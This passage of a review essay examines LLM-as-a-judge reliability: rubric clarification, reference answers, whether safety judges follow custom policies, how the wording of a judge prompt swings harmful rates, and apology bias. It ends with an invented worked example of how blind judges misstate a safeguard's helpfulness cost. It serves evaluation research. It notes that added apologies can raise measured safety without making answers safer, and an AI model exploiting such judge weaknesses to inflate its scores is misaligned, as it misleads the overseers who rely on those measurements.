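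Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners wouldn't reveal this, because two of the three examiners were lenient on these essays. A strict judge would have lower agreement and not be chosen.

#### Making judges agree

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying the parts of a rubric that judges disagree about makes the judges more accurate. They used five judges from three companies. A language model split each rubric into clauses, and the researchers found the clauses on which the judges' verdicts differed most. An editing model then rewrote those clauses using the judges' explanations, without seeing any human ratings. In a control condition, it rewrote the same number of other clauses.

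On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the new rubric raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses instead of the disputed ones had almost no such effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' rank correlation with the expert ratings did not improve, changing by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement changed by enough to count under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance.

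This probably happened because the editor could see that a clause was unclear but not how the human raters had understood it. Suppose the rubric for the ticket sorter asks for outputs that are "suitably brief". One judge takes this to mean a single word, and another takes it to mean a short paragraph. An editor who sees only their disagreement might settle on "two to four sentences". The judges would then agree with each other, but they would all mark down the one-word answer BILLING.

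Judges can also make the same mistake even when a clause has only one sensible meaning. One medical criterion requires that a response ask the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku recorded a pass even though its own explanation correctly stated that the response failed the criterion.

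Clarifying a rubric may still help, despite Han and Kim's results. The interval includes a small improvement on SummEval, and on the medical dataset the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the items. The editor was also a Claude model, like three of the five judges, so it may have produced wording that those three happened to interpret the same way. Han and Kim sensibly advise that disagreement among judges can show which clauses are unclear, but that deciding what a clause should mean takes human ratings or the original instructions.

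### When a detailed rubric adds little

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the BiGGen Bench results. They compared three prompts, none of which included a reference answer. The generic prompt asked only for a quality score. The second named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it, and the third added a definition and usually a description of each score. The tests covered 34 criteria from eight datasets. The table shows some of the average correlations with human scores.

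| Judge or dataset | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Conversations (TopicalChat) | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Stories (TheNextChapter) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
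| Step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe) | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved when it was given the name of the criterion, and the full rubric added almost nothing. The smallest Llama model gained more from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it than with the name alone.

The averages also hide large differences between criteria. The judges' correlation with people stayed at about 0.31 for fluency and about 0.71 for completeness under every prompt. Both are familiar ideas, and the judges agreed with people about as well without a definition as with one. The full rubric helped most with unusual criteria about how engaging a text is, such as whether a story is surprising. It also raised the correlation for harmlessness from 0.486 to 0.928. For insightfulness, naming the criterion helped, but adding the full rubric cancelled most of the gain.

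Part of the conflict with Yamauchi and colleagues arises because the results come from different changes to the prompt. The finding that detail adds little comes from comparing a named criterion with a full rubric. Going from a generic prompt to a full rubric raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation by 0.055. In the nearest equivalent on BiGGen Bench, adding the criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.151 when it had no reference answer. That is still nearly three times as much, although the models and datasets differ.

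The content of the criteria probably accounts for much of the rest. Fluency means roughly the same thing for any news summary, so a judge can apply it without help. But a criterion written for one BiGGen Bench item can include requirements specific to that item, which the judge may have no other way of knowing. This fits the sufficiency condition, because a rubric can improve a verdict only by adding something the judge couldn't already work out. It also fits Han and Kim's results on SummEval, where having a model reword the whole rubric without adding anything new changed the judges' agreement with people by less than 0.01.

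The results on fluency don't justify leaving out an operator's requirements, because a judge can't work these out from a general knowledge of good writing. Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs to the judge and found that stating the requirements reduced false positives the most.

### References for questions with one right answer

When a question has a single correct answer, a judge without a reference tends to accept too many wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the judges' decisions in some settings, and the changes generally matched human annotators' verdicts on a subset of the answers. The 85% is the most extreme case, so it doesn't indicate how often a typical judge is wrong.

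The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a specially trained judge whose agreement with people fell much less without a reference answer, from 0.69–0.75 to 0.63–0.68.

This generosity contrasts with Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, where judges without the source rejected too many sound claims. A missing input can evidently raise or lower scores, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

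Whether a judge needs the reference answer depends largely on whether it can answer the question itself. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), analysts with finance degrees labelled 1,200 model answers to maths, reasoning and business questions. Judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one that a person had written or corrected. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the analysts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

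| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4, all questions | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4, questions it got wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

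On questions that a judge couldn't answer, giving it a reference answer it had written itself helped only a little, which makes sense because the reference repeated the judge's mistake. These are the questions on which a benchmark most needs a reliable judge. The problem may not show in the overall figure when the judge answers most questions correctly.

The analysts also had the human references, so some of the agreement in the last column comes from people and judges using the same references. That is a problem only if the references are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had experts write the business references and verified each one at least twice.

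GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero, and wrote that there was no triangle. The area is 3, so a judge that trusted this reference would reject every correct answer. The quality of the reference could matter more than that of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the analysts more than the much larger GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

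#### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge may also fail to follow a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones. They told 13 judges to grade by the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have counted as correct.

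On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. Most of its errors were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues instead chose a replacement that the judge already treated as correct, which is good evidence that the errors came from the conflict between the reference and what the judge otherwise treated as correct. Larger models weren't reliably better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

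Some of this resistance is reasonable. In that test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. A careful human grader would suspect a mistake in the answer key. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, GPT-4o still scored 77.1%.

The problem matters when requirements are hidden because an operator's rules can make an odd answer correct. If the rules put refund requests under OTHER, a judge convinced that the double charge is about billing might mark the right output wrong. Newer judges seem less likely to do this. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the science questions. A version of Qwen 3 trained to reason before answering lost 13.8, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

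### References for tasks with many good answers

A judge can also rely too much on a reference. Kumar and colleagues tested this on FRANK, the set of news summaries in which their judge had to find the sentences with errors. Each article comes with a human-written reference summary, and the judge received the article, the reference summary, both or neither.

| In the judge's prompt | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
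|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary only | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article only | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the reference lowered it by 0.160, undoing 82% of that gain. With both texts, the judge found slightly more of the errors, but only because it flagged far more sentences.

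The reference summaries were good, but a news article has many acceptable summaries, and each leaves out different facts. If the reference doesn't mention that a minister resigned, a judge comparing another summary with it may report the resignation as unsupported, even though the article confirms it. Kumar and colleagues measured these false positives but not their cause. They suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the right passage.

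Two repeat runs gave almost the same results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment used one judge and one dataset, and the scores depend on a language model matching the judge's complaints to the marked errors.

The result was different on HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer. A judge with only the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the source material and 0.645 for a judge with neither. Adding the reference to the source material improved the score by 0.051. Some of the improvement from the reference came easily, because a correct answer repeats it. The share of made-up answers that the judge caught is a fairer comparison, and it rose only from 0.850 with the source material to 0.882 with the reference.

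By this standard, BILLING is a safe reference for the ticket sorter, whose task has one right output. A sample reply would be a riskier reference for a support chatbot. If the sample explained how to request a refund and the chatbot correctly told the customer where to find past invoices, the judge might mark the invoice advice as wrong.

The BiGGen Bench results complicate this rule, because references helped there on tasks that often have many good answers. But the two judges had different tasks. The BiGGen Bench judge rated overall quality, and its prompt included the reference as an example of a 5, along with an instruction to score by the rubric. The FRANK judge looked for factual errors and apparently treated the reference as evidence. Neither study tested whether this explains the difference, but it would be easy to check by running the same judge on a sample of human-labelled answers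 with and without the reference.

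## Whether safety judges use the policy they are given

A safety judge is an LLM that decides whether a request or answer is safe. Teams use safety judges to screen messages in live products and to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The verdict depends on a safety policy, and policies differ between deployments. A newspaper's writing assistant has to handle violence and drug use that a general chatbot might avoid, and a service may allow questions about wine in one country but not in another.

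In the ticket example, the friendly reply includes a request for the last four digits of the customer's card. One company may allow this, while another forbids any request for card details. By the sufficiency condition, a judge without the policy must be wrong at one of them. Supplying the policy fixes this only if the judge applies it, and safety training has already given most language models a firm standard for what counts as unsafe.

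### Measuring sensitivity and steerability

The broadest test of this comes from Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They tested 13 judges, ten of them general-purpose models and three trained specifically for safety classification, on three sets of data with human labels:

- **MultilingualPrompts** has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which need local knowledge to understand.
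- **NovelPrompts** has 194 English requests that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, when the training data of many of the judges ended.
- **SORRY-Bench** is a public benchmark, from which they took 1,000 unsafe requests with models' answers.

For the first two, the standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information on most of these topics counted as low severity and therefore safe.

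Alloula and colleagues split a verdict into two steps. The judge works out what a request is about and how severe it is, and then applies the policy to that reading. Sensitivity measures whether added context changes the verdict, presumably through the first step:

$$\text{Sens}_j = \frac{\#\{i : v_j(x_i, c_i, s) \neq v_j(x_i, \text{none}, s)\}}{N}$$

Here $v_j$ is the verdict of judge $j$, $x_i$ is one of $N$ requests, $c_i$ is a short explanation of an unfamiliar term or event, and $s$ is the policy. The symbol $\#$ stands for the number of requests on which the two verdicts differ. Steerability keeps the request and any explanation fixed and changes the policy from $s$ to $s'$:

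$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{\#\{i : v_j(x_i, c_i, s') \neq v_j(x_i, c_i, s)\}}{N}$$

A judge that reverses 39 of 779 verdicts under a new policy has a steerability of 0.05. Both measures count changes whether or not the changes are correct, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with human labels.

### Removing or changing the policy

Removing the safety definition changed the judges' average accuracy by at most about 0.02. Alloula and colleagues think the standard policy was close to what the models had learned in training. Murugadoss and colleagues found that a definition of fluency also gave the judge little new information. A good score under a conventional policy therefore can't show that the judge is using the policy.

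The researchers then tried two less conventional policies. Under Policy A, all self-harm content counted as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Under Policy B, any mention of the five topics counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new labels required them to change over 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

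The gap between 5% and 15% may overstate the problem, because the judges' balanced accuracy was only 67% under the standard policy. A judge that had already wrongly marked a neutral question as unsafe did not need to change its verdict under policy B. The drop in accuracy doesn't have this weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image safety, uses a stricter measure that gives credit only when the verdicts on the same image are right under both policies.

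#### Renaming the verdicts

Alloula and colleagues next removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same material into classes 1 and 2. Steerability more than doubled. The table shows balanced accuracy under the changed policies. The changed policies for SORRY-Bench were different from the others, to suit its categories.

| What the judge read | Policy A, safe/unsafe | Policy A, classes 1/2 | Policy B, safe/unsafe | Policy B, classes 1/2 |
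|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts, requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| MultilingualPrompts, with answers | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| NovelPrompts, requests | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| NovelPrompts, with answers | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench, with answers | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Renaming raised accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but usually by less than 4 points. In one of the other two, it cut accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing. After renaming, the judges were more likely to change their verdicts, but they did not always change the right ones.

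The prompts differed in more than the names. The published template for classes 1 and 2 states the outcome for each topic directly, while the safety template goes through severity levels. Clearer wording might explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the two prompts were similarly accurate under the standard policy.

### The explanation from priors

Alloula and colleagues explain these results with two priors, or beliefs that a judge brings from training, one about what a request means and one about whether that kind of content is unsafe. A new policy or explanation acts like evidence in a Bayesian update, so it moves a weak prior a lot and a strong one very little. The word "unsafe" has strong associations from safety training that the label "class 1" almost entirely lacks.

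The results for context fit this account. On NovelPrompts, explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe requests caught. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On MultilingualPrompts, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the regional terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

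A control experiment fits this pattern less well. The researchers wrote an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Two of the three specialised safety judges did much worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to MultilingualPrompts, where every request counted as safe under it, even the harmful ones. Most judges correctly rated them all safe, but the Claude models, Tiny Aya and one safety judge made errors on more than 15%.

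A strong prior about harmful content probably isn't the whole explanation, because most judges would then have struggled here. Judges may find it easier to follow a policy that is obviously about something else than to notice two altered lines in a familiar one, but the study didn't test this. Its prompt also required a verdict without an explanation, and its strongest judges date from 2025, so newer models that reason at length might do better.

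#### Policies that are harder to guess

Removing the policy hurts performance far more when its rules are specific to a deployment. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, withheld such rules from three small models, and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points as the models defaulted to answering "safe". The sufficiency condition predicts this result, which doesn't contradict the 0.02 effect that Alloula and colleagues found for a conventional policy.

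A more revealing test removed only the rule that an unsafe example had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%. Shuffling the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points. A judge's verdict can therefore depend on having a policy without depending on the specific rule that decides the case.

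In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) asked models whether posts used a slur hatefully or in the friendly way that members of the targeted group sometimes use it. Adding definitions of the two uses changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. An explanation that quotes the policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the verdict.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to directly measure how much two small open models resist a new policy. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 69.4% of its decisions to remove health claims when given a more permissive policy, but only 10.2% of its decisions to allow them when given a stricter one. The second figure covers every claim the model had allowed, including true ones that the stricter policy also allows, so many of the unchanged decisions could be correct.

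Long policies cause a different kind of failure. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SafePyramid* by asking models to list every rule that a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Models should have no prior about invented concepts from safety training, so the lowest score reflects difficulty in working through the policy rather than resistance to it.

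Exact match is a strict standard, since each policy had 16 to 33 rules on average and a typical conversation broke about six. Language models also assigned the reference labels, and experts checked a sample, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. But not all the errors were near misses. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a prohibited statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. More reasoning helped mainly on the harder policies, where it raised a more lenient matching score by 5.5 and 14.5 points.

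### Rewording a policy and changing it

A good safety judge should change its verdict when a policy changes in substance and keep it when only the wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on records of AI agents at work. They define policy invariance by three principles:

1. Two policies with the same meaning should produce the same verdict.
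2. Moving from a strict policy to a lenient one should change verdicts in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.
3. Any remaining instability should fall mainly on ambiguous cases.

For the first principle, a language model rewrote a six-point safety policy by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people checked each rewrite used in the analysis and had to agree that it preserved the original's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and level of risk. Their judgments can still be debatable, as one published example replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", which a lawyer might not accept as equivalent.

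A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed, so Weng and colleagues subtracted this background rate, or jitter:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}(T)$ is the share of verdicts that change after rewrite $T$, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that differ between identical runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed about 14% of its verdicts when the exceptions moved, but also changed 5.0% with no edit, which leaves an excess of 9.1 points.

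| Judge | Jitter (%) | Excess, all equivalent rewrites (points) | Excess, exceptions moved (points) | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Three of the four smaller judges changed significantly more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than jitter would explain. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, did not. In the last column, nearly every change went from unsafe to safe.

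Weng and colleagues found that a real change altered 32–71% of verdicts, while cosmetic changes altered a few percent. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to both "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. The cosmetic effect still matters when an evaluator compares two systems whose scores differ by only a few points.

Their figures for the third principle also need care. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that they came from equivalent rewrites of the policy for clear cases. But three of the five rewrites counted were equivalent, and half to three-quarters of the cases were clear, so roughly 30–45% of changes would fall in that group if they occurred at random. GPT-5.6-sol has an unreasonable share of 31% despite showing no excess changes, so its share may be entirely jitter. That share alone lowers its overall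 invariance score to 0.54, which the researchers label "Fragile".

#### Do judges follow a change in strictness?

Alloula and colleagues found that about 5% of verdicts changed when the policy changed, while Weng and colleagues found that at least 32% did. Differences in design may explain the gap. Alloula and colleagues point out that the other study used only four judges and one kind of policy change. That change was also unusually easy to follow, because the judge had to choose "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. A judge could do this without paying much attention to the six criteria.

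The results on clear cases support this reading. Weng and colleagues counted a case as clear when human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agreed. A change in strictness should therefore not change the verdict on most clear cases, yet the four smaller judges changed their verdicts on 30–68% of them, compared with 34–78% of the ambiguous ones. Some of these changes may be right, because the experiment's policies weren't the standards used for the human labels. But a change in the expected direction doesn't show that a judge drew the line between safe and unsafe in the right place.

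It may be easier to make a judge stricter or more lenient overall than to change how it treats a particular topic. This can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because policy B was stricter on every topic and the judges still changed too few verdicts. The material also differed, with one study using requests to chatbots and the other records of agents' actions. Both studies show that putting a policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee verdicts that follow from it.

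### Judge wording and measured harm

Small changes in wording can add up to a large change in a benchmark score if they push verdicts in the same direction. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, and half asked for one overall assessment. Some prompts in each half also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

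Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to judge six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Changing only the wording, while keeping the structure and persona the same, moved this share by up to 20.1 points. It was 20.3% when the system prompt was "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when it was "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

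Few evaluators would expect those two sentences to matter. Zhang ran each prompt only once, so random variation explains some of the difference, but random changes in both directions would mostly cancel out in an overall rate. The effect varied by model. GPT-4.1's rate moved by 2.1 points, while the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 83.6% of resamples of the data.

Most of the variation came from copyright. Its harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Harassment didn't move, because the judge found no harmful answers there. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six-model average moved. The shared definition of harm fits copyright badly, because it isn't obvious whether a copied or paraphrased passage is "actionable information".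 As with the disputed essays in the Thai bar exam, the written standard left a question open, and here the judge's answer changed with the wording of the prompt.

This may also explain why Alloula and colleagues found that most judges' accuracy stayed steady when the prompt was reworded in three ways. The researchers' policy had no copyright category and spelled out what counted as severe for each topic. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, if the changes offset each other.

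Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment shows that the harmful rate changes with the judge prompt, but not which prompt is right. For DeepSeek V3, 37.5% could be closer to the truth than 13.3%. A published harmful rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact judge prompt.

### Apologies and other surface features

The wording of an answer can also mislead a safety judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) used 576 safety-related requests to test 11 judges released in 2023 and 2024. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the model writes them. The researchers added a one-sentence apology and refusal to the start of such answers and left the rest unchanged. The two versions were equally unsafe, so a judge comparing them should have called a tie.

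GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the version with the apology safer, with a net preference of 97 on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-4o's net preference was 83. The apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus, and Command R preferred the version without it.

That test exaggerates the practical effect, because real comparisons involve answers that differ in more than one sentence. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to one model's answers in ordinary comparisons between two models, that model's win rate rose by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the answers shifted the win rate by up to about 30 points. Making the answers wordier without changing their meaning shifted it by less than 2.5 points, so the judges showed little of the length preference that affects many helpfulness judges.

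Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge that treats an apology as a sign of refusal will often be right. It will be wrong when a model apologises and then complies. A safeguard that made a model apologise more could therefore raise the model's safety score without making its answers safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three judges, chosen for good agreement with people or for opposing biases. This reduced the effects of apologies and answer order but didn't remove them. The human annotators had more explicit guidance than the judges because they had received training and a detailed rubric. The study didn't test whether giving the judges that rubric would have made them rely less on apologies.

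## How hidden requirements distort the measured cost of safety

Safeguards can make a model safer but less helpful, for example by causing it to refuse harmless requests or leave out details that a customer needs. The helpfulness cost of a safeguard is how much the system's helpfulness score drops when the safeguard is added. If the judge can't see the system prompt, some of the measured cost may come from the judge's errors.

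### Scoring harm and helpfulness

Evaluators usually give each version of a system one score for harm and another for helpfulness, then plot one against the other. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo et al., 2026) tested a simple safeguard, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests. On one set of adversarial prompts, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B from 48% to 31%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 2% to 8%.

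Safety training can make a model less useful in ways other than causing refusals, so researchers often add general tests of ability. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of safety and general reasoning examples before the usual training on instructions. They measured harm on nine benchmarks and utility on nine others. GPT-4.1-mini did the grading wherever a program couldn't, using five prompts.

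| Judge prompt | What the judge sees besides the response | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | The harmful request | Six harm benchmarks |
| Refusal | The request, and whether it is harmful or benign | Three harm benchmarks and one test of excessive refusal |
| Maths | The problem and a reference answer | Two utility benchmarks |
| Truthfulness | The question, with lists of right and wrong answers | One utility benchmark |
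| Pairwise helpfulness | The instruction and another model's answer | AlpacaEval |

None of these prompts includes the system prompt that the models received, which told them to be helpful and safe and to think before responding. This probably matters little, because that system prompt hardly restricts the form of an answer. The judge's prompts also don't mention that the software capped every output at 512 tokens. If one model reached that limit more often than another, its unfinished answers would look like poor work.

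Only AlpacaEval relies on the judge's general idea of helpfulness, and it is one of seven benchmarks in the main utility average. Zhao and colleagues left out two others that shared sources with their training data. An error of 7 points on AlpacaEval therefore moves the average by 1 point. This is too small to explain the main result for Qwen3-4B, whose average utility rose from 47.6 to 73.1 while its rate of successful attacks fell from 34.1% to 6.6%. But an error could change the ranking of methods with similar scores. After one kind of further training, the two best methods for Qwen3-8B scored 78.3 and 78.1, and a change of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval would close that gap.

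Zhao and colleagues also checked their judge against three others, which agreed with it on 98.1% of a sample of 500 responses. The sample came from the harm benchmarks, so the check can't reveal errors in the helpfulness comparison. It also can't reveal the effect of information that all the judges lacked, because every judge had the same prompt.

### The bias in a measured cost

Let $H_0$ be the system's average helpfulness without the safeguard and $H_1$ its average helpfulness with it, both judged by the full task specification. A blind judge reports $S_0 = H_0 + b_0$ and $S_1 = H_1 + b_1$ instead, where $b$ is its average error. A positive $b$ means that the judge is too generous. Subtracting one score from the other gives

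$$\underbrace{S_0 - S_1}_{\text{measured cost}} = \underbrace{(H_0 - H_1)}_{\text{true cost}} + \underbrace{(b_0 - b_1)}_{\text{bias}}$$

When a team compares versions of a system with and without a safeguard, the judge's error cancels only if it is the same on average for both. For example, if the judge takes 3 points off every output from both versions, then $b_0 = b_1$ and the error cancels. But safeguards often change how long an answer is, whether it contains warnings and how often the model refuses, and blind judges can misjudge all of these.

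Even a consistent judge can introduce bias if it compresses the scale. For example, if it always reports $S = 5 + 0.5H$, its error depends on how helpful the output was, and every measured cost is half the true one.

### Three safeguards for the ticket sorter

The following numbers are invented. The ticket sorter receives 100 messages and outputs a bare, correct label for 80 and a friendly reply for the other 20. A correct label is worth 10 points to the company, and a friendly reply is worth 0 because it stops the company's program, so true helpfulness averages 8.0. A blind judge that sees only the customer's message gives each label 2 points and each friendly reply 9, for an average of 3.4.

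The company trains the model to write only what its instructions ask for, so that it can't make promises about refunds. The model now outputs just a correct label every time. True helpfulness rises to 10.0, but the judge's average score falls to 2.0.

**Added warnings.** Another safeguard makes the model warn customers about fraud. In 30 of the 80 cases where it used to output only a label, it now adds a sentence such as "Never send your full card number by message." The program can't read these outputs, so true helpfulness falls to 5.0. The judge gives each of them 4 points because the advice is at least somewhat useful to a customer, so the average judge score rises to 4.0.

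Suppose the system prompt also forbids the model to label any message that contains a full card number. The model must instead output a fixed refusal, and the program then deletes the message and asks the customer to write again. Ten of the 100 messages contain a card number, and the original model labels them anyway, so true helpfulness without the safeguard is 7.0 under this policy. With the safeguard, the model refuses all ten and true helpfulness is 8.0, but the judge gives each refusal 0 points and its average score falls to 3.2.

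| Safeguard | $H_0 \to H_1$ | $S_0 \to S_1$ | True cost | Bias | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief outputs | 8.0 → 10.0 | 3.4 → 2.0 | −2.0 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Added warnings | 8.0 → 5.0 | 3.4 → 4.0 | +3.0 | −3.6 | −0.6 |
| Required refusals | 7.0 → 8.0 | 3.4 → 3.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

A negative cost is a gain. The judge gets the sign wrong for all three safeguards. Its scores show a cost for the two that help the company and a gain for the one that harms it.

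The third result doesn't depend much on how the judge scores refusals. If it gave each refusal full marks, the measured gain would be 0.8, still less than the true gain of 1.0. The remaining error comes from the 2 points it gave each forbidden label.

### How the mix of tasks changes the ranking

These errors are large because every task in the example has a strict format. Most evaluations also include ordinary conversations, where a judge may need only the user's message. If strict-format tasks make up a share $p$ of the test and the judge's error cancels on the rest, the overall bias is $p$ times the bias on the strict-format tasks.

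Suppose the company also uses the model for ordinary conversations. There, the safeguard for brief outputs lowers the helpfulness score by 0.8 points because answers lose useful detail, and the warnings lower it by 0.3 points because they are tedious. The judge measures both effects correctly.

| Strict-format tasks | Brief outputs, true cost | Added warnings, true cost | Brief outputs, measured | Added warnings, measured |
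|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 50% | −0.60 | 1.65 | 1.10 | −0.15 |

When no tasks require a strict format, the warnings reduce helpfulness less than the brief outputs do. When more than about 9% of tasks require one, the brief outputs reduce it less, but a judge that cannot see the requirements still favours the warnings, and by a growing margin.

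A team that realised its test had too few strict-format tasks might add more to match its real traffic. With a judge that can't see the output specification, this would make the measured costs less accurate, so the team would also need to show the judge the specification. Showing the specification without adding the tasks wouldn't be enough, because the test would still have too little of the work on which the two safeguards differ most.

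### Evidence for the parts of the argument

No published experiment appears to have compared a safeguard's measured cost with and without the output specification in the judge's prompt. The claim that hidden requirements distort this cost is therefore based on the formula, whose arithmetic is certain, and on how blind judges behave in other settings. The typical size of the bias is unknown.

The closest experiments each lack part of the comparison. Kumar and colleagues hid format requirements from a judge and measured the damage its advice caused, but they didn't compare versions of a system with and without a safeguard. *Contextualized Evaluations* changed what judges knew about the user, and the judges' favourite models changed, but it didn't measure safety.
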